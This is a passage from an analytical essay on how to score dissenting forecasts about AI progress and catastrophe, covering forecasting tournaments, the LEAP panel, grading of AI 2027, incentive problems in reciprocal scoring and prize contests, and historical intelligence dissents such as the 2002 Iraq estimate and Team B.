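The results also don't prove that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated. The participants were all fairly skilled and had similar scores, which makes any link hard to see. Scores on a few dozen questions are also partly luck. If luck and other noise shrank a true correlation of 0.3 to 0.2, a study of 100 people would miss it about half the time. And accuracy across nuclear weapons, climate and AI may reveal less about a person's judgment of AI than accuracy on AI questions alone, but too few AI questions had resolved to rank individuals that way.

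Participants who gave low probabilities of catastrophe from AI did not score better on accuracy. Before the results came in, Hadshar had reported that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave the lowest probabilities of catastrophe. This seemed to favour the sceptics, but the scores suggest that skill at predicting other people's forecasts was not a good proxy for accuracy.

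The tournament's journal paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that people with strong concerns about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This might mean that people make bolder forecasts when nobody will be able to check them soon. It might also mean that the concerned forecasters expect a few years of ordinary progress followed by something much worse, which would be consistent. In either case, their short-run forecasts provide little information about whether their long-run ones are right.

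### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Members of the public also answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, in the first results, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between people.

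AI progress has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the score covered only 15 problems, so the model had solved five and the median expert had expected about two. Four earlier models had solved one each, but they had solved three different problems between them, which makes the jump to five less dramatic.

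In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared more of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd, a panel member, had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
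| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The panel's experts later gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than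 most of the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

But this kind of check is biased against people who forecast slow progress. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026, a higher score in 2025 already shows that the forecast was too low, whereas a forecast that is too high can't fail until the deadline. An early review will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if the errors turn out to be balanced once all the questions have resolved.

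Superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did in at least one field, forecasting itself. In early 2026 the panel predicted when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. Forecasting is the field superforecasters know best, so their earlier date suggests that they underestimated AI elsewhere partly because they knew less about the technology.

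Their early date may not have reflected confidence in AI, though. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes superforecasters who thought AI might win because of how the test works. The human baseline dates from a single round in 2024, many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and developers can enter many systems until one succeeds by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objections are reasonable.

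The panel's experts and superforecasters have also moved somewhat closer together. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of watching AI improve seems to have brought these groups closer together than months of argument did in the 2022 tournament. But the question was about AI's importance, and agreement on that doesn't imply agreement on whether AI will kill people.

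One widely noticed result from the panel was misleading. The institute presented it as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. Someone who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", should have answered 20%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, described the problem, and the institute corrected its report, as readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted. Anyone scoring dissenters could easily make the same mistake of treating a forecast of other people's opinions as a forecast of events.

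### Forecasts that were too fast

People who expected rapid progress also made many mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven bold public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, judging four wrong and one right. The wrong ones were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad.

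The website selects the loudest predictions, so a success rate of one in five is not a fair estimate of how well technology leaders forecast. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd's assessment is more favorable to company leaders. Someone who allowed six to 18 months for the events the leaders expected within six would have done fairly well.

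A similar discount would have improved the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had moved at about 65% of their scenario's pace. At that pace, two years of predicted progress would take about three. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

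Some researchers thought AI might improve suddenly in 2025 and complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by August. Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210.

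Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. An organisation that responded by giving less weight to forecasters who expected fast progress would have made its estimates worse just before language models began to improve rapidly.

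The fairest test of people who expected rapid progress is a survey by the website AI Digest, because all its questions had the same deadline, the end of 2025. Half of the 421 respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

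| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
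| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters, most of whom were concerned about AI, came much closer on benchmarks than the tournament's participants had, with some forecasts too high and others too low. But they were forecasting only a year ahead and could see recent scores, while the tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and for up to three years ahead. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

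In the survey, people who expected such AI later than 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than people who expected it by then, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally skilled. This fits the tournament's finding that short-run scores cannot settle long-run disputes.

According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, survey respondents who gave a high forecast on one indicator tended to give high forecasts on most of the others. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and the model's FrontierMath score of 24% exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave higher forecasts. The date someone responded may therefore have affected their forecasting score more than their judgment did.

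### Revised forecasts in November 2026

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters revised their estimates after the evaluation group METR studied progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, this surprised the *AI 2027* team about as much as the Olympiad surprised the superforecasters.

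All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost every task before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano, whose Olympiad forecast had been too low, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

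The direction of forecast revisions is informative, even though revising a forecast doesn't show that it is now accurate. The *AI 2027* team had also shortened its timelines in April, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the team's timelines again slightly in August. Three changes in the same direction could be a coincidence, but they could also mean that the team was reacting too little each time. Mowshowitz argues that many forecasters have made this mistake and should have updated months earlier on what the companies were already saying. He also worries that some are now going too far, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

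The agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because many were reacting to the same METR report. If METR overestimated the speed-up, those forecasters will all be wrong. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings before arguing for a slower forecast.

One of Tadepalli's objections is that AI speeds up researchers less than some of them report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own staff about such a trade, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that researchers work about 1.3 times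 as fast and that overall AI progress is only 10–12% faster. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much. He attributes much of the rest of Anthropic's acceleration to extra computing power for experiments.

His other main objection would stand even if METR were right. The report is about how fast AI can improve AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think the difficulty lies elsewhere, for example in collecting data about other kinds of work, and METR did not study that. At least this dispute is one the two sides can settle fairly soon. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether AI has replaced the researchers at any leading company and, if it has, whether superhuman ability in other fields followed quickly.

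### Forecasts of harm

Almost all the forecasts that can be scored so far are about what AI can do, but sceptical and concerned forecasters mainly disagree about what will happen as a result. In the 2023 collaboration, the two sides gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform humans at most mental work by 2100, so faster progress does not directly refute the sceptics. It does undermine their expectation of a long delay, which was one of their reasons for putting the risk by 2100 so low.

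The few results that come closer to harm are mixed. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people without expertise, so even a concerned group underestimated the danger here. But the rating is OpenAI's judgment of what its models make possible, and it can rise without anyone being harmed. OpenAI also replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest had expected the question to have no clear answer.

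Cautious forecasts have been more accurate about the wider effects of AI. Respondents expected public concern to rise far more than it did. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster than almost anyone expected.

Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence for either side. Suppose a sceptic gives a 0.01% chance of an AI disaster in a certain period and a concerned forecaster gives 1%. If no disaster happens, the odds that the sceptic is the better forecaster rise by only about 1%. Turning even odds into 2 to 1 would take about 70 independent periods like this, but a single disaster would shift the odds a hundredfold towards the concerned forecaster.

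The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, and most are also about progress and its economic effects. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that would be stronger evidence for the experts than any of the four AI results so far, but it would not show whether such a system was dangerous.

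## How can dissent be scored when the main question will not resolve for decades?

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 until the catastrophe happens or the century ends, and by then the score will be too late to help anyone decide which dissenters to trust. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk partly because feedback on accuracy is slow.

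Even in 2100, the outcome may do little to settle which forecasters were right. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that will favour a sceptic who said 0.12% over a concerned forecaster who said 20% by only about 1.25 to 1. One outcome is also almost no evidence of calibration, and even 100 forecasts are too few to measure it when probabilities are small. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none will. If none does, a forecaster who correctly said 1% every time will look too pessimistic.

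### How many near-term questions would it take?

Imagine two forecasters who answer a series of independent questions that resolve soon. One gives every event a 5% chance, the other gives every event 20%, and one of them is right. Each event that happens moves the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of 4, because 20% is four times 5%. Each event that doesn't happen moves them towards the first by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If 5% is right, the average movement towards the first forecaster, in natural logarithms, is

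0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) − 0.05 × ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.094 per question.

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires a change in the log odds of ln 20, or about 3.0. If 5% is right, this takes about 32 questions on average. If 20% is right, the log odds move by an average of about 0.14 per question, so it takes about 21. Luck matters a great deal with this few questions. If 5% is right, the odds after exactly 32 questions will be at least 20 to 1 only about half the time.

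The same calculation for other pairs of forecasters gives much larger numbers.

| Forecasts | Questions needed if the lower is right | Questions needed if the higher is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 32 | 21 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 445 | 213 |
| 5% and 6% | 3,200 | 3,000 |

The last row is the most discouraging because people who disagree about catastrophe often agree about the next few years, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in the 2022 tournament. At ten minutes a question, 3,200 questions would take each forecaster more than 500 hours.

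Correlation between questions raises the number needed. As a rough rule, if every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, *n* questions are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.02, it takes about 87 questions to match 32 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, no number is enough, since even a million questions would be worth only about ten. Questions about AI could easily be this closely related. An organisation could add questions about elections or the weather, but these would test something further from the dispute. The cruxes that resolve by 2030 are closer to it, but even the best of them would narrow the gap only slightly.

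### Reciprocal scoring

An organiser can compare forecasters with one another instead of waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. The organiser then reduces each person's payment by the squared distance between their prediction and the actual median.

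A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should expect its answer to be close to the truth, so their best guess at the group's median is also their own best guess about the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, one that people can settle on without talking to one another.

Unfortunately, they could also settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could do serious modelling and all say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, the lazy answer no longer wins. The organiser can also keep the groups anonymous so that friends can't coordinate.

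Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and new Covid-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group expected no score, another expected a score based on what happened, and the third expected a score based on the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower is better.

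| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes for central estimates, and slightly worse when participants had to give a whole range. This is a good result, but Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants were predicting people they probably considered much better forecasters than themselves. This gave them more reason to aim for the truth than if they had been predicting their equals.

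In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted in the summer of 2020 how 13 policies would affect Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). But their combined median forecast for total deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021, which the typical forecaster had considered less than 5% likely. Agreement between independent groups can come from a shared mistake.

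Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this accurately gave much lower estimates of the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the figures for human extinction from any cause by 2100.

| Skill at predicting others | Superforecasters' estimate | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
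| Worst fifth | 7% | 32% |

*The Returns to Science* suggests that the people who best predicted others' estimates plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. Another explanation is that people tend to assume others share their opinions. The median estimates were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, so an expert at 1% who made this assumption would be nearly right about others, while an expert at 32% would be badly wrong. This explanation better fits the later finding that skill at predicting others was a poor guide to accuracy.

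### When the minority is right

Reciprocal scoring can penalize a dissenter for being right. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 20% and the other group's median is 1%, a forecaster who knows the true chance will score worse by reporting it than by reporting 1%.

| The forecaster's report | Reciprocal penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.036 | 0.160 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.196 |

The honest report would get a better Brier score, but a report that matches the other group's mistake gets a better reciprocal score. A sceptic who was right about a low risk would have the same problem if scored against a group of concerned forecasters.

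In the model used by Karger and colleagues, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. Their best report is an average of what they believe, weighted by how much they care about the truth, and what they expect others to say, weighted by how much they care about the prize. If our dissenter believes 20%, expects others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best report is (20% + 3 × 1%)/4, or 5.75%. An assessment body would then record a serious disagreement as a mild one.

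Karger and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which a forecaster has read an important article that the other group has probably missed. They recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can expect the other group to know about it too.

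This answer works better for public information than for secrets. If each person's chance of finding the article is 1%, the whole team will miss it about 61% of the time. If the evidence is a confidential test result at an AI company, the team may have no chance of finding it. Even someone who finds the evidence has to persuade much of the team before the median moves. Larger teams also don't help a dissenter whose colleagues have all seen the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

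Of the 19 participants in the Covid-19 study who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their true beliefs, typically by about 15%. Four of the 19 thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they themselves might have information the other team lacked.

An organisation could avoid much of this by asking each forecaster, as the tournament did, for their own forecast and the forecast they expect others to give. It could use the forecasts of others' views to check whether dissenters understand the majority, and publish each forecaster's own forecast without adjusting it.

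### Prizes for the best forecaster

A forecaster can also have a reason to exaggerate dissent. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but this is not their best strategy if only the top forecaster wins anything. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to beat their rivals should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

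Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 20% chance of happening. A single prize goes to whoever comes closest, and a random draw breaks ties. If all ten say 20%, each has a 10% chance of winning. But anyone who says 19% will win outright if the event doesn't happen, which they all consider 80% likely. Others will then say 18%, and so on down to zero. Once nearly everyone says zero, a forecaster has a better chance of winning by saying 100%, because they could be the only winner if the event happens.

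If all ten panel members believe the event has a 20% chance of happening, the contest is stable when eight of them say 0% and two say 100%. Each of the eight has a 0.8/8 chance of winning and each of the two has a 0.2/2 chance, so everyone has a 10% chance and nobody gains by switching. A reader would wrongly conclude that the panel sharply disagrees.

Lehmann finds that most experiments on scoring unverifiable answers pay a bonus only to the top performers, which distorts the incentives they are supposed to test. Karger and colleagues also did this in their experiment, paying $100 to each of the five most accurate people in a group. An organiser can instead pay everyone according to their score. Jens Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that awards a single prize using lotteries in which a better score gives a better chance of winning.

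No payment scheme removes the desire to influence policy. Lehmann notes that these methods assume forecasters don't care what anyone does with their answers, which is plainly false of many people who forecast AI risk. If a perfect Brier score earns $100 and the worst score earns nothing, a dissenter who believes the probability is 20% but reports 60% loses $16 on average. Someone who thinks the exaggeration could help bring about or prevent a law may accept that loss, and if the question will not resolve in their lifetime, they lose no money by exaggerating.

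### Bets on a catastrophe

Having forecasters bet money could discourage exaggeration, but a concerned forecaster who bets on human extinction can never collect. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a surviving winner might still be unable to collect, because the loser might be dead or bankrupt and the courts might not be working. Lehmann compares this to a company that asks a consultant how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay when the quarter is over. The consultant gets nothing if the company fails, so the consultant earns the most by answering zero.

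Paying forecasters in 2100 according to their Brier scores has the same flaw. They can collect the money only if no catastrophe has happened, and in that case the penalty is the square of the probability they gave for one. Someone who believes the probability is 50% would earn the most by reporting 0%.

Paying in advance changes who bears the risk. A sceptic could give a concerned forecaster $1,000 now, and the forecaster could promise to return $1,100, plus ordinary interest, if there has been no catastrophe by 2100. Leaving out the interest, a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% expects to repay $880, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% expects to receive about $1,099. Both expect to gain, and the concerned forecaster has the money while it is still useful. Any repayment between about $1,001 and $1,250 would leave both expecting to gain.

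But this bet is also a 74-year loan. The sceptic has to trust the borrower's heirs to repay it, and if the sceptic demands collateral, the concerned forecaster can't spend the money, which defeats the purpose of paying in advance. Accepting the bet also reveals little about a forecaster's beliefs. Even the maximum repayment of $1,250 adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to the interest rate, so someone who wanted a loan might accept whatever they believed about AI. The same disagreement about the next four years would add about 5.7 points a year. Advance payment is therefore much more informative for forecasters who expect a catastrophe soon than for those who expect one late in the century.

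### Newer work on small probabilities and unresolved questions

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Since then, Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) have tested several ways of scoring forecasts of unlikely events. Scoring people against the group's combined estimate made them significantly more accurate than not scoring them, and worked about as well as the Brier score. They also found that asking people to choose from lists of yes-or-no options took twice as long as having them type a number, and that more people dropped out. An assessment body could use these results to get more careful estimates from its members, but a score based on the group's estimate still penalises a lone dissenter who is right.

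A mixed score could reduce that penalty over time. In a 2023 study that Lehmann describes, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock scored resolved questions against the outcome and open questions against the group's estimate. This method identified skilled forecasters earlier than past results alone did, especially when few questions had resolved. But the scores on open questions predicted later accuracy very well in one dataset and hardly at all in the other.

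*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) uses a market to decide which side to believe. Participants say whether they endorse a statement, and they trade an asset whose value depends on how many people endorse it. For example, the asset might be worth 40 cents if 40% of people endorse the statement. If the price is 30 cents, buyers make money, and the method follows the buyers' view of the statement even if most people rejected the statement. In the paper's tests, this did better than following the majority. The method resembles the surprisingly popular method and probably has the same weakness in a long-running public dispute.

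Choice-matching, another method in Lehmann's review, links the distant question to ones that resolve soon. It groups forecasters who give similar answers about 2100, and each person's pay depends partly on how well the rest of the group predicts near-term events. A sceptic who pretended to be concerned would therefore be paid partly on the predictions of people whose judgment they distrust. But this incentive to answer honestly disappears if sceptics expect concerned forecasters to do just as well on the near-term questions, and so far neither side has a clear advantage.

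An organisation could also score the reasoning behind a dissent, which is available immediately. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analysed the written explanations of forecasters in the US intelligence community's tournament, some of whom had been randomly assigned to training in probability. The 214 trained forecasters wrote longer explanations than the 199 untrained ones and used more of the kinds of reasoning the training had emphasised, but they were not reliably more accurate. If an organisation gave dissenters more weight for good explanations, they might learn to write better explanations without making better forecasts.

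A simpler option, for disputes that an expensive investigation could settle, is to check only a random sample of the forecasts. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. A panel and its dissenters could forecast the results of 20 possible safety tests, and the organisation could pick two at random and run them. Nobody would know beforehand which forecasts would count, so everyone would have a reason to answer all 20 honestly. This would let the organisation score dissenters within months on questions it could not otherwise afford to answer, though it can't reveal whether there will be a catastrophe by 2100.

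## Have recorded dissents been right in other institutions?

Intelligence agencies, central banks and regulators have recorded dissents on many questions that, unlike the risk of an AI catastrophe, now have answers.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. According to the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), most agencies thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme around December 1998. Their case relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

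The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It accepted Energy Department experts' view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought it far more likely that Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes, and how little Iraq had done to hide the purchases. It also called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". INR found the evidence inadequate and refused to predict when Iraq might have a weapon, but it did not conclude that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

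The Energy Department's dissent was narrower. In the US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a September technical note, and again in the October estimate, the department's intelligence office disputed the purpose of the tubes but accepted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. This combination is strange because INR considered the tubes central to the case for a revived programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other evidence gave even odds of a programme and that tubes meant for centrifuges would raise the odds to 6 to 1. An agency that thought the tubes were for centrifuges should have put the probability of a programme at 86%, and one that didn't should have stayed near 50%.

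After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no revived nuclear programme, so INR had been right to doubt it. The group also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The estimate had stated flatly that Iraq had both kinds of weapon, and its key judgments record no dissent on that point. A reader who took the lack of dissent as a sign of reliability would have trusted this claim more than the nuclear one, though both were wrong.

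The estimate gave some dissents more prominence than others. The Energy Department's objection was a sentence in brackets. A summary of INR's view came at the end of the key judgments, where a busy reader could find it. But the claim about African uranium was on page 24, and INR's doubts about it were in an annex on page 84.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version released to the public left out the dissents by INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force, which had questioned whether Iraq's drones were mainly for chemical and biological attacks. Where agencies disagreed, the public version used phrases such as "most analysts assess". Readers could tell that somebody disagreed, but not that the doubters included the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. The White House released the missing passages in July 2003, after the invasion. The Parliament of Australia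 published a copy with those passages underlined.

The National Journal (2006) reported that a one-page summary delivered to President George W. Bush in early October 2002 included the view of INR and the Energy Department that the tubes were for conventional weapons. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration. But INR's right to have its dissent recorded gave it no control over what officials told the public. When senior officials first discussed the tubes publicly in September 2002, they spoke as if nobody disagreed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003).

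### Team B

In the mid-1970s, members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union and proposed that outsiders examine the same data. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. There were three outside groups, together called Team B. Two studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet objectives.

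The third group became famous. Its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers "deliberately selected" members who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had twelve weeks to find out whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested.

CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a later history, compares the group's claims with what happened.

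| Team B's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile missile-defence system | It did not |
| It might convert its mobile SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It converted none |
| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to limit its strategic forces | Its leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

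Team B also thought that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge the West directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking disarmament. The CIA's history is not a neutral source, because the CIA was the main target of Team B's criticism, but the number of bombers is a matter of fact.

Team B was right that the agencies had underestimated Soviet forces in the past. In 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. The Air Force dissented with a forecast of 600 to 900, and the actual number was 1,371. The agencies' forecasts remained too low for several more years. By the mid-1970s, however, their estimates generally overstated the threat, according to the CIA history. Team B was correcting for the earlier underestimates, so averaging in its view would have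 made the estimates worse.

The Air Force's dissents followed a similar course. In 1966 it said that Soviet leaders wanted at least as many strategic weapons as the United States, which the other agencies came to accept a few years later. In 1976 it said that the Soviets had come much closer to being able to win a war at every level. INR dissented in the opposite direction that year and was closer to the truth. It doubted that the Soviet position would improve enough over the next decade to change Soviet leaders' behaviour much. A dissenter who always argues for a greater threat will look perceptive whenever the majority underestimates it. An assessment body should therefore look at a dissenter's whole record, including the years when the majority overestimated the threat.

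The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the exercise, arguing that some of the analytical mistakes Team B identified persist in US assessments today. Even the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, which calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", agrees that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. Team B could be right about a weakness in the agencies' method and still produce a worse forecast than they did.

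The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the third group's findings. The two technical groups were more useful, with give-and-take between outsiders and agency analysts. The committee supported outside reviews in principle but wanted reviewers with a broad range of views. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents, which could make either side's case look stronger than it was.

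Senator Gary Hart attached a separate view to the committee's report. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He also pointed out that the participating departments could already dissent from any estimate, and often did.

### Why vindicated dissenters are a biased sample

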